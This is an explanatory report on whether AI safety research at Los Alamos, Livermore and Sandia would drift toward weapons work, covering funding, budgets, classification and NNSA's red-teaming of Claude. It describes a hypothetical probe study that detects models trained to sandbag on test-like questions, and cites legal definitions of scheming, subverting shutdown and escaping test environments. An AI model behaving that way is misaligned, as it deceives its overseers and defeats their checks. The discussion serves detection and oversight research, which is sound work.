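# Would AI safety research at US nuclear weapons laboratories bend toward national-security missions?

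## What are the weapons laboratories, and how could their mission bend AI safety research?

The weapons laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear weapons. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy. They also do a good deal of open science, operate some of the world's largest computers, and have growing programs in artificial intelligence. Since 2025, several members of Congress have proposed that the department or NNSA test the most advanced AI models. AI safety research could therefore end up at laboratories whose main work is nuclear weapons. The worry is that weapons, intelligence and defense work would gradually take over this research, or that classification would keep its results from the public.

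### The laboratory system

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, each overseen by one of its offices. The civilian Office of Science oversees ten, according to the department's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. Some of the ten have a single purpose, such as Fermilab in particle physics, while others, such as Argonne, work across many fields. Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley are also among the ten. NNSA oversees three laboratories, and other offices oversee the remaining four.

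The three weapons laboratories are the largest of the 17 national laboratories. According to undated staff figures in the National Laboratories' *Our Labs*, Sandia employs 10,600 people, Los Alamos 10,000 and Livermore 6,500, together about 45 percent of the staff at all 17. Berkeley employs 4,000 and Argonne 3,350.

Los Alamos, founded in 1943 to build the first atomic bombs, and Livermore, founded in 1952, design nuclear weapons. Each is responsible for the safety and reliability of what NNSA's *Locations* calls the nuclear explosives package, the part of a weapon that produces the nuclear explosion. Los Alamos designed five of the seven weapon systems now in the stockpile and maintains four of them. It also makes plutonium cores for warheads. Sandia develops the non-nuclear components and does the systems engineering for every US nuclear weapon. A contractor runs each laboratory, and an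 NNSA field office supervises the contractor.

The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992. Since then the laboratories have kept the weapons working through experiment and simulation, a program known as stockpile stewardship. The laboratories have big computers because of this work. NNSA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023* (2024) presents the agency's simulation program as a response to the end of testing.

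A civilian AI project would have precedent at these laboratories. Livermore does climate science and biology, and Los Alamos does astrophysics. But the Los Alamos agenda for fiscal year 2026 defines the laboratory's mission as solving national security challenges and presents its science as a means to that end.

### AI safety research and interpretability

AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring and reducing the harm they can do. The field exists because nobody writes a modern AI model's behavior line by line. Engineers train the model using a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. A model trained this way can be very capable and still do things its makers didn't want or foresee.

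The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill, describes the worst of these fairly well. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system that alters its own safety constraints without authorization, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts attempts to shut it down. "Scheming behavior" means deceiving the people in charge of the system, for example by hiding what it can do.

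Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. A federal AI statute, available on GovInfo, already lists the closely related field of "algorithmic explainability" as a research topic, along with safety and robustness.

In a hypothetical example of such work, a laboratory group wants to know whether it can tell from a model's internals that the model is giving a wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly. This matters because a model that underperforms on purpose in safety tests would look harmless. The group downloads a model whose weights are public and trains several copies to answer wrongly when a question's wording suggests a test and correctly otherwise. It then runs many thousands of questions through each copy and records the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. The activations for one question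 at one layer form a long list of numbers, the vector *h*.

Next the group fits a probe, a very simple classifier. The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The group chooses *w* and *b* so that *p* comes out near 1 when the model is withholding a right answer and near 0 when it is not. Then it tries the probe on questions and on model copies that played no part in the fitting.

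A high score could mean only that the probe has picked up test-like wording, so the group tries the probe on honest copies given the same wording, where a good probe should detect nothing. While the model runs, the group also subtracts from *h* its component along the direction *w* and checks whether the right answers come back. If they do, the probe has found something that helps produce the behavior. The group repeats the study, which has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, on larger and larger models, and this takes a great deal of computer time. It publishes the paper, the code and the altered models so that others can check them.

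### Why anyone would put this work in a weapons laboratory

The most obvious reason is that the laboratories have large computers and people who know how to use them, for both classified and unclassified work. The government restricts classified information, by law or executive order, to people who hold a clearance and need to know it. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design, special nuclear material and the use of that material for energy. In June 2026 NNSA announced a cloud computing environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, for data at the Secret/Restricted Data level.

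Secure buildings matter because some tests need a company's actual model weights, which a foreign government would want to steal. Clearances matter because only someone who knows warhead design can judge whether a model's answer about it is accurate enough to be dangerous. The government already relies on this expertise. According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, the department, through NNSA, leads federal testing of frontier models (the most capable ones) for nuclear and radiological risk.

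Lawmakers want to build on it. The 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a testing program that developers must join. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into public websites. A House bill introduced in July 2026, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would direct NNSA to run a program on nuclear risks from AI. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's drive to use AI in research, also brings the laboratories together with AI companies.

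The probe study would benefit from these laboratories' computers, but it uses a public model and ordinary questions, so security clearances and guarded buildings would add little.

### Four ways the work could bend

From here on, research "bends" when the mission of its host or sponsor changes what it studies, how fast it moves, who learns the results or whether it survives, and neither the findings nor the needs of safety justify the change. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the group with the probe works at a weapons laboratory.

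The group's research questions may drift toward its sponsor's needs. The group plans to spend its second year studying commercial models that act as office assistants, but the available money is for checking AI models that predict how weapon materials age. The group knows how to write that proposal, wins the funding, and does useful work. The office assistants go unstudied, even though no official has forbidden the group to study them.

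A law of December 2025 makes drift of this kind more likely. Under the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, NNSA's money for AI research, AI programs and the associated computers "may only be used to support the nuclear security missions" of the agency. How much safety research this wording allows is debatable. NNSA uses AI models as fast substitutes for slow weapons simulations, so it needs to know when a model is wrong. That need could justify much of the research on reliability, but less of the research on deception, because a substitute for a physics simulation has no operator to mislead. Deception research is easier to justify for the reasoning models from industry that Los Alamos National Laboratory, in its agenda, plans to use as agents across its staff's work. The agenda also has managers aiming for progress that "positions the Laboratory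 for NNSA AI funding", which is ordinary for a research institution but is also how a sponsor comes to influence the questions researchers study.

The laboratories may assign staff and computers to weapons work first. Suppose a problem turns up in an aging warhead in March. The processors that the group had booked go to stockpile simulations until August, and two of the group's five members move to the classified side to help. The group finishes with results for small models only, so it cannot answer the question it cared about most, whether the probe still works on large ones. Few people would say that the laboratory chose wrongly. The 2025 law also puts weapons work first. It allows the laboratories to support national-security AI programs run by bodies outside the department, provided that those bodies pay the full cost and the support does not interfere with the nuclear security mission.

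The laboratories may keep results secret. Suppose the probe fails on one common type of model, and the group's report explains how to build a model that defeats it. If a reviewer decides that a foreign government could use the explanation, only cleared readers will see the report, and companies that use similar probes will keep relying on them. A less serious problem would be a review that ends in approval but takes 14 months, by which time every model in the paper is obsolete.

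The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would allow much of this. Its program would offer classified testing, give each company a report on its own system, and send Congress a plan that summarizes the outcomes, but the bill does not require publication. Secrecy can also arise outside the weapons laboratories, so moving a program to a civilian agency would not by itself make its records public. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new federal process for advanced AI, many of whose details remain confidential.

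Finally, the program may close or be converted to another use. For example, the group might lose its budget line in its fourth year, and an intelligence agency that likes the probe might offer to pay for a version that examines foreign models for hidden abilities. The staff would keep their jobs and the software would keep improving, but the public research would stop. Conversion is harder for outsiders to spot than closure, because the group may keep its name and much of its equipment.

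### The four tests

Each of these troubles depends on somebody having a particular power, and the power is usually easier to establish from records than the motive. That gives four questions to put to any program, past or proposed:

- Who paid for the work? Whoever covers the salaries and the machine time can usually decide whose jobs run first. Where several bodies paid, it matters whether the work could have gone on without the largest of them.
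- Who chose its questions? The researchers, an outside panel, the laboratory's managers and the sponsor are all possible answers. A sponsor can choose indirectly, by writing the call for proposals.
- Who could read its results? The answer may be everyone, only cleared people, or only the payer. Delay counts too, as does the release of conclusions without the data behind them.
- Who could end it? This includes the power to reassign its people or hand its tools to someone else.

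The answers may be mixed. A military office may pay for research that university scientists design and publish freely, and a civilian office may pay for work that nobody outside it ever sees. An unfavorable answer shows that someone could have bent the work, but only the program's history can show whether anyone did.

### Security work that is also safety research

Much national-security work on AI is also safety research. If a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, finding that out before release reduces the harm it can do, and a weapons laboratory is the natural place to test for it. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Senate Commerce Committee aide said that testing whether a model can design a nuclear or biological weapon might need national-security expertise. Outside testers, the aide said, might have the expertise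 to find out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape their testing environments.

The pending bills differ in how much of AI safety they cover. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) explains that an "AI nuclear incident" under the House's ATOMIC Act includes a model generating Restricted Data or giving help likely to be used to acquire a nuclear weapon unlawfully. Scheming counts if it relates to weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles. The Senate's Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers all scheming, as well as threats to critical infrastructure and civil liberties. It would therefore cover a model that hides its abilities from a hospital, which the House definition would not.

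Whether a program has bent therefore depends on what it was for. A team that Congress set up to test for nuclear misuse has not bent if it spends seven years doing that. The group with the probe would have bent if it ended up doing the same work, however well it did it. Whether secrecy is justified likewise depends on what is withheld. A list of the bomb-design questions that a model answers correctly is dangerous in itself, so keeping it from the public protects people. It is much harder to justify withholding the fact that a probe fails on a common type of model, because the companies and researchers who could repair the fault need to know about it.

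A program-by-program check would miss one case. Congress could fund only nuclear-misuse testing and call it the national AI safety program. Every project would keep to its purpose, but the laboratories would have no public program for research on deception and loss of control.

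## Who pays for and directs research at weapons laboratories and at open-science laboratories?

The government owns the 17 national laboratories, but contractors hire the staff and run the sites at 16 of them. These 16 are federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. Federal purchasing rules give an FFRDC closer access to government plans and data than an ordinary contractor. In return, it must act in the public interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms.

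### How the contracts work

Lawrence Livermore National Security, a company whose members include the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel, runs Livermore. The University of California alone runs Lawrence Berkeley, a nearby Office of Science laboratory. Because the same university helps run both the weapons laboratory and the open-science one, the differences between them come mostly from their sponsors.

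In practice, federal program managers and laboratory managers settle the yearly plans together, often in fine detail, although in principle the Department of Energy decides what work it wants and the contractor decides how to do it.

The department reimburses the contractor's allowable costs, including salaries, and adds a fee, part of which usually depends on a yearly grade. NNSA rates the contractor on goals it sets for nuclear weapons work, other security work, science, operations and leadership. The Office of Science gives its contractors letter grades in eight areas. Three concern research: scientific results, the building and running of research facilities, and the management of research programs.

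Suppose a weapons laboratory's contractor can earn $40 million in graded fee, with 40 percent tied to weapons work and 15 percent to science. A ten-point drop in the weapons score would cost the contractor $1.6 million, while the same drop in the science score would cost $600,000, so the contractor has a stronger financial incentive to protect its weapons score. AI safety research would affect the fee only if the people who write the evaluation plan included it.

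The fee is small compared with a laboratory's budget, and few researchers think much about it. Losing the contract is a bigger threat. The department put the Los Alamos contract out to bid after years of safety and management problems, and Triad National Security took over in 2018. Most of the staff kept their jobs, as they usually do when the contractor changes.

### Where the money comes from

The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) break down the department's own spending at each site. The shares below come from the president's request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. "Nonproliferation" is NNSA's account for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and countering nuclear terrorism.

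| Laboratory | Overseen by | Request | Weapons activities | Nonproliferation | Office of Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | NNSA | $3.20 billion | 88.6% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | $6.75 billion | 89.3% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Berkeley | Office of Science | $0.83 billion | 0.7% | 2.8% | 92.2% |
| Argonne | Office of Science | $0.75 billion | 2.9% | 6.3% | 78.8% |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | $1.86 billion | 5.5% | 11.4% | 56.6% |
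| Pacific Northwest | Office of Science | $0.62 billion | 20.1% | 38.6% | 22.5% |

Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group critical of Livermore, puts nuclear weapons activities at roughly 89 percent of the laboratory's 2027 budget request. This is correct, since $2.837 billion of the $3.204 billion requested is for weapons activities. The share was similar, at 86.7 percent, in the 2026 budget that Congress enacted.

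The "weapons activities" budget account pays for many things besides warheads. At Livermore it includes $579 million for laser fusion and $233 million for simulation and computing, as well as money for guards, building repairs and cybersecurity. Programs to modernize particular warheads receive $268 million, about 8 percent of the laboratory's total. The account can pay the salaries of both a physicist who publishes openly and an engineer who works on a warhead.

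The tables also leave out most money from outside the department. Livermore does work for the Defense Department, other agencies and companies. If outside payers brought in a hypothetical $400 million, the weapons share of the total would be about 79 percent. That wouldn't necessarily make the laboratory more civilian, since many of the payers are security agencies. *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*, a chart by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, another campaign group, puts work at Los Alamos for outside payers such as the Defense Department, the FBI and the CIA at an estimated $225 million a year, about 3 percent of the laboratory's total.

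Tri-Valley CAREs infers that Livermore's AI work must also be mostly about nuclear weapons. The budget share alone can't establish this, because a laboratory could fund much of its AI work from the small civilian part of its budget. The group itself lists particle physics and quantum technologies among Livermore's Genesis Mission projects, but argues that even basic science may strengthen the staff, models and computers that weapons programs use. That is plausible, but outsiders can't measure the effect because Livermore has not said how much each project will receive.

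The December 2025 law that ties NNSA's AI money to nuclear security missions better supports the inference. NNSA accounts would supply 97 percent of the Department of Energy's money at Livermore in 2027. The rest, about $82 million, would have to cover climate science, the electric grid and all the department's other civilian work there.

A program's share of the budget is also a poor guide to how safe it is from cuts. In *Huge Increase for "Modernizing" Nuclear Weapons Production; Science Budget Slashed*, Tri-Valley CAREs reports a 32 percent cut in Livermore's Office of Science money from its 2025 level. The cut from 2026 would be 26 percent, from $51 million to $38 million. Biological and environmental research at Livermore would lose about 80 percent from either year's level. But computing research, the kind of civilian funding an AI safety group might hope to win, would triple to $9.7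 million.

### Secrecy, foreign researchers and computers

Livermore does classified and open research side by side, often with the same people. The budget tables don't separate the two, and a weapons budget line can pay for either. Berkeley does no classified research on its site, so a group there can hire a student without a clearance, show the student everything, and discuss the work freely with visitors. At Livermore, the same group would have to consider which building it was in and who was present.

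Foreign researchers need approval at both kinds of laboratory, but the weapons laboratories have stricter rules. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 generally bars citizens of several countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, from the non-public areas of weapons laboratories unless the Secretary of Energy grants a waiver. This matters for AI research because many of the field's best students at American universities are Chinese citizens.

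Livermore also reviews papers, talks and software before authors can release them. Reviewers check for classified information, export-controlled technology, other sensitive material and possible patents. The review is routine for most open science. Authors at Berkeley also have to follow export and patent rules, but they don't normally wait for a classification review before submitting a paper to a journal.

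The weapons laboratories publish a great deal despite the review. Livermore programmers began Slurm, free software that schedules jobs on many of the world's supercomputers. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes research publication as routine across the laboratories and counts more than three million research items in the department's public archive. The count shows that openness is normal, but because it covers the whole department over many decades, it can't show what share of the weapons laboratories' work is published or how long publication takes.

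The Department of Energy keeps separate computers for open, controlled and classified work. Livermore's El Capitan, one of the fastest machines in the world, runs classified simulations for the nuclear stockpile, and a smaller machine, Tuolumne, handles unclassified work. Berkeley's computing center serves thousands of researchers at universities and laboratories, who apply each year for computing time. Seven laboratories also have testbeds, smaller systems for trying out AI hardware and software. According to the department, some of these are open to outside researchers and others are available only through joint projects. A weapons laboratory can therefore host open AI research on an open machine, but the research group can't count on access to the laboratory's largest one.

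### One proposal, four sources of support

Suppose the group with the probe for deliberately wrong answers works at Livermore. It wants three years of salaries and a large block of computer time to test the probe on bigger models. It can ask in four places, and different people make the decision in each.

The obvious source of direct program funding is NNSA's simulation and computing program, which would spend $233 million at Livermore in 2027. A Livermore program leader would have to put the study into the yearly plan, and a federal manager at NNSA headquarters would have to accept it. Because of the 2025 law, the group would need to tie its proposal to models that weapons scientists use. Either manager could redirect the work in the next yearly plan, or sooner if a weapon problem came up. Laboratory reviewers could delay the paper, and NNSA could ask for changes if it considered the results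 sensitive. The laboratory or NNSA headquarters could stop the study, and Congress could cut the program.

The group could instead apply to the Office of Science's computing research program. Outside scientists would score the proposal, and a federal program manager would decide whether to fund it. The manager would have no reason to ask for a weapons connection and would find it awkward to change the research question mid-grant. But the manager also writes the call for proposals, and if the call were for AI for fusion, the group would have nothing to apply for. If the group won a grant, Livermore would still review its publications. The Office of Science could end the funding at renewal, or earlier if Congress cut its budget.

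**Laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD)** is money that a laboratory's management awards to staff proposals. The laboratory raises it by adding a charge to its other programs, so weapons work pays for much of it. By statute, LDRD at a weapons laboratory gets between 5 and 7 percent of the department's national-security money there. If all the NNSA money requested for Livermore counted, that would be $156 million to $218 million in 2027. The lower figure is about four times what the Office of Science would spend at Livermore. LDRD is probably the best source of money at the laboratory for a researcher with her own idea.

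Laboratory scientists and managers review proposals for Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), the director's office selects among them, and the Energy Department's local office must agree. No outside customer sets the research question, but the law steers the work toward defense. It describes LDRD as a way to keep a weapons laboratory strong in defense-related sciences, and it allows weapons money to support LDRD only where the work serves the department's national security mission. Managers can interpret that condition broadly, and they have supported a good deal of basic science under it. A study of deception in AI models would fit easily enough under the same interpretation.

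Managers could redirect an LDRD project at a yearly review or decline to renew it. Publications go through the usual review, with no sponsor to add conditions. The harder problem is that the project normally has to end after about three years. By then the group needs a regular sponsor, which at Livermore is usually NNSA. Researchers who chose their question freely can therefore spend the last year looking for a weapons application.

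In a **Strategic Partnership Project**, an outside body pays the laboratory's full cost. An intelligence agency might want the probe for foreign models, or an AI company might want a test of its own product. The payer and the laboratory agree on a statement of work, which a department official must approve after checking that the work fits the department's missions, does not interfere with its programs, and does not put the laboratory in direct competition with private companies. The last condition could make AI testing harder to approve, because private firms also sell it.

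The payer has the most control in this arrangement. It can redirect the work by amending the agreement or stop it by ending payment. The department can also pull the laboratory's people back if its own programs need them. An intelligence agency can classify what it pays for, and a company can insist on time to review a paper or on keeping its own data out of it. A charitable foundation, by contrast, could write free publication into the agreement, though Livermore's reviewers would still have to clear the paper.

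An AI safety group could apply to INCITE, which awards time on the largest open supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Outside experts score the science, computing staff check that the code can use the machine, and the managers of the two computing centers make the awards. The managers can take back unused hours, and they can end an award or decline to renew it. But they have little reason to change a project's research question, and they don't decide when papers from open research come out.

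Computer time at Oak Ridge gives the group more freedom than its other sources of support, but it doesn't cover salaries, so the group still depends on whoever pays its staff. If NNSA moved two members of the group to weapons work, the computer time would go to waste.

The judges might also be the wrong ones for AI research. Glenn Lockwood left a department laboratory to work in the AI industry. In his 2024 response to a department inquiry, *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, he argued that most of the country's AI expertise lies outside government research, so outside AI experts should help judge who gets the time. Otherwise the department might support projects that look new to scientists in other fields but have flaws that AI researchers already know about. He also wanted faster decisions, even if that meant more failures. Lockwood was speaking for himself, and his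 new employer's industry would gain influence from the change. His case for speed is strong, since a yearly application round is slow for a field in which models become obsolete within months.

The group would probably combine these sources, for example using LDRD for salaries and INCITE for computer time. No single refusal would then end all its work at once, but several people could each delay it.

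### The 2027 request and what Congress did with it

Civilian funding helps AI safety research only if it lasts. The administration asked for $7.139 billion for the Office of Science in 2027, down 13 percent from $8.250 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). It asked for $27.4 billion for NNSA's weapons activities, up 35 percent. Livermore's total funding from the Energy Department would rise by 21 percent, while Berkeley's would fall by 20 percent.

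The administration wanted to cut science while spending money on AI elsewhere in the department. One summary table in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows science spending rising 1 percent, to $8.349 billion. That total exceeds the reduced science figure by exactly the $1.2 billion requested for a new Office of AI and Quantum plus $10 million for a new Office of Fusion. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang 2026) reports that the $1.2 billion would come from unspent hydrogen money and go largely to three AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne. The same request would reduce the Office of Science's mathematics and computing research. An interpretability group might have had more supercomputers it could apply to use but fewer grants to pay its staff.

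The House Appropriations Committee rejected most of this. Its bill would give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, $275 million more than in 2026, and the Office of AI and Quantum nothing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The Congressional Research Service reports that the committee also approved $22.1 billion for weapons, about 8 percent more than in 2026 instead of the proposed 35 percent.

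The Senate moved more slowly than the House. *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate* (Picon, 2026) described appropriators in July as stuck on the full-year bills, with a stopgap funding bill in prospect. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its energy and water bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, and the two chambers still had to agree on a final figure.

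Recent history suggests that Congress won't enact the 13 percent cut. The president asked for a 14 percent cut for 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Science, Clean Energy Programs Avoid Cuts in Bipartisan Bill* (2026) reported that lawmakers would reject many of the proposed science cuts, and the Office of Science received slightly more than the year before. Still, a laboratory that has to plan for a large cut every spring may hesitate to hire people for a five-year safety program.

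Cuts to civilian science can also shift an open laboratory toward security work. Office of Science laboratories already do some of this work, including classified work. Under the 2027 request, Oak Ridge would get about 17 percent of its Department of Energy money from NNSA accounts, including $90 million for tritium and defense fuels. The share is higher at Pacific Northwest, in Washington State, where NNSA accounts supplied 41 percent of department money in 2026 and would supply 59 percent in 2027. NNSA's spending there would rise by only 14 percent. The share would grow mostly because the department proposed to cut all its other funding for the laboratory by 44 percent.

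## What AI safety work do the weapons laboratories do now?

Most of the AI work the weapons laboratories have announced since the start of 2025 uses AI to speed up their existing research, including weapons research. A smaller part tests whether commercial models could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. The laboratories also publish some general research on interpretability, robustness (whether a model still behaves properly when someone tries to trick it) and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend). This research is the most similar to the probe study, but it appears to be the smallest of the three categories.

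### Commercial models in weapons research

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply its reasoning models to the national laboratories. It planned to install one on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer suited to AI, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network the same year. The Energy Department announced on August 28 that Venado had started running OpenAI models for research on the nuclear stockpile, according to Exchange Monitor's *Los Alamos launches OpenAI models on Venado supercomputer* (2025).

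After the move, only people with a clearance could use Venado, a large AI computer. If the group with the probe had been using Venado, its university collaborators would have lost access, and a reviewer would have had to approve any results before they left the network. Los Alamos had an obvious reason for the move, since stockpile data can't leave classified systems. The laboratory should also get more computing capacity for open work. NNSA (2026) presented plans in July 2026 for two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission for classified work and Vision for unclassified science.

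According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned to review each nuclear-related use of its models at the laboratories and to have its own researchers with security clearances advise on these projects. Suppliers don't usually have this kind of influence over which weapons-laboratory projects use their products.

Livermore chose Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for general use by its staff. Anthropic said wider access would support research on nuclear deterrence, energy and materials science. Much of this use is probably routine, such as writing code or summarizing papers, and is weak evidence of the laboratory's research priorities. The Genesis Mission is better evidence because the government had to write down what it wanted AI to do.

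### The Genesis Mission

President Trump started the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, and the Energy Department is building a shared AI platform for it with universities and companies. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) describes the mission as a $5 billion program. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that the 2025 tax and spending law had already given the department $150 million, available through 2026, to develop AI models with industry.

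By July 2026 the department had selected nearly 300 projects for funding. According to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026), the largest award was $60 million over three years for a project led by Idaho National Laboratory to speed up nuclear power plant construction. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, so the mission has brought the weapons laboratories some civilian AI work.

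The department also published a list of 26 challenges for the mission. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven that focus on nuclear weapons and national security:

- Combining sensor data, simulations and intelligence reports during a nuclear emergency
- Digitizing eight decades of weapons test records and other nuclear research
- Planning and steering experiments at NNSA's research facilities
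- Speeding up the exchange of designs between the sites that design weapons and those that produce them
- Detecting signs that nuclear material is reaching the wrong hands
- Automating safety paperwork at hazardous nuclear sites
- Tracing nuclear material back to its source

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* places another NNSA challenge, on materials for "strategic deterrence", among the civilian ones. Under that challenge, AI agents would invent and test methods of purifying plutonium and give scientists only the best options to review. Counting it, eight of the challenges, or 31 percent, are for NNSA's mission.

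The other 18 challenges cover subjects like fusion, water supply, biotechnology and the electric grid. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Livermore, told Scientific American that much of this science also has security uses. A particle accelerator, for example, can help show how particles behave inside a weapon. He is right, but much of physics has security uses, and that overlap doesn't make the water-supply challenge a defense program.

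None of the 26 challenges is about AI safety itself. The one with "ensuring safety" in its title concerns the safety of nuclear facilities. Several applications do include safety methods. The challenges on nuclear emergencies and proliferation call for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Other NNSA challenges call for audit logs, human approval and estimates of uncertainty, and the civilian challenge on nuclear power plants calls for explainable AI.

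A safety researcher could still find relevant work on this list. If AI agents decide which plutonium methods the scientists see, the scientists need to know whether the agents are discarding good options or misreporting test results. Studying this would be real deception research with an important use, but much of the work would probably be classified, and the findings might not apply to other systems. A researcher who wanted to study deception by AI office assistants could not apply under any of the listed challenges.

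NNSA responded to the executive order within a week, on December 1, 2025, with a request for ideas titled "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security" (NNSA, 2025). It asked AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks for proposals by January 23, 2026, in four areas: classified AI development and deployment, training data preparation, model development, and partnerships. NNSA's new Secret/Restricted Data cloud is one possible place to run classified models. NNSA's stated aims included faster development of nuclear weapons and "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". AI safety researchers have long worried about self-improving models, because each round of improvement can introduce behavior that nobody has checked. None of the four areas is about controlling such models, although a company could have raised the subject in its proposal.

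### Testing whether models could help build a weapon

The weapons laboratories' best-known AI safety work is on misuse. A 2024 agreement between the Energy and Commerce departments sets out the Energy Department's lead role in testing AI models for nuclear risks (Department of Energy, 2024). The Energy Department also intends to evaluate models for chemical and biological threats. It can test models before and after release, in classified or unclassified settings, and offers Commerce access to its computers where existing procedures allow.

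Los Alamos began with biology, announcing a study with OpenAI in July 2024. The study would test whether GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, could help people do practical laboratory work. Experts and beginners were to use the model while carrying out standard tasks, such as growing cells and inserting foreign DNA into them, as harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. Earlier tests had mostly used written questions, which don't show whether a beginner could follow the answers at a laboratory bench. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership*, OpenAI called the collaboration successful and said it expected broader work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to follow.

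NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude in April 2024 to see whether it would give out dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After about a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic started to build a classifier that could detect dangerous nuclear requests in ordinary use.

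Anthropic says NNSA began by writing a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a level of classification that let it share the list with Anthropic. The company turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. It then wrote test prompts based on examples from NNSA, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

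The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal roughly how Anthropic made up the test. If *f* is the share of dangerous prompts, and every error was a missed dangerous prompt, then

(1 − 0.948) × *f* = 1 − 0.962

so *f* is about 0.73. A set of 300 prompts would have contained about 219 dangerous prompts and 81 harmless ones.

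Eighty-one harmless questions is a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless nuclear questions would have a 44 percent chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them. That error rate would matter a lot in real use, because nearly all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 such conversations are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of them but would also flag 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

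The classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East when Anthropic tried it on a portion of real conversations. A second program, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gives no error rates for real use.

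NNSA withheld some classified weapons knowledge from Anthropic, as the law requires for Restricted Data, and Anthropic withheld its users' conversations from NNSA. They used artificial prompts to work together without sharing either. Anthropic offered to share the approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The company's public account includes the test figures but not the indicators or the prompts. This secrecy is easy to defend because a list of indicators would help people evade the classifier.

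The need for the classifier is hard to judge from outside because the best evidence would be NNSA's red-teaming results, which the public can't read. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. But a model might help by explaining public physics, combining facts from different fields or finding mistakes in a user's plan. The disagreement is about how much such help is worth to someone trying to build a weapon.

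It is also unclear whether the collaboration is continuing. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Livermore at the time. In Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026), an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

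On August 27 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labeling it a security risk (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The Pentagon maintains that a second designation, made under a different law, still applies, and Anthropic is challenging that designation in an appeals court. The Energy Department seems friendlier. Its top IT official said that "everybody wants" Claude (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). NNSA may well be testing Anthropic's models again, if it ever stopped, but this isn't publicly known.

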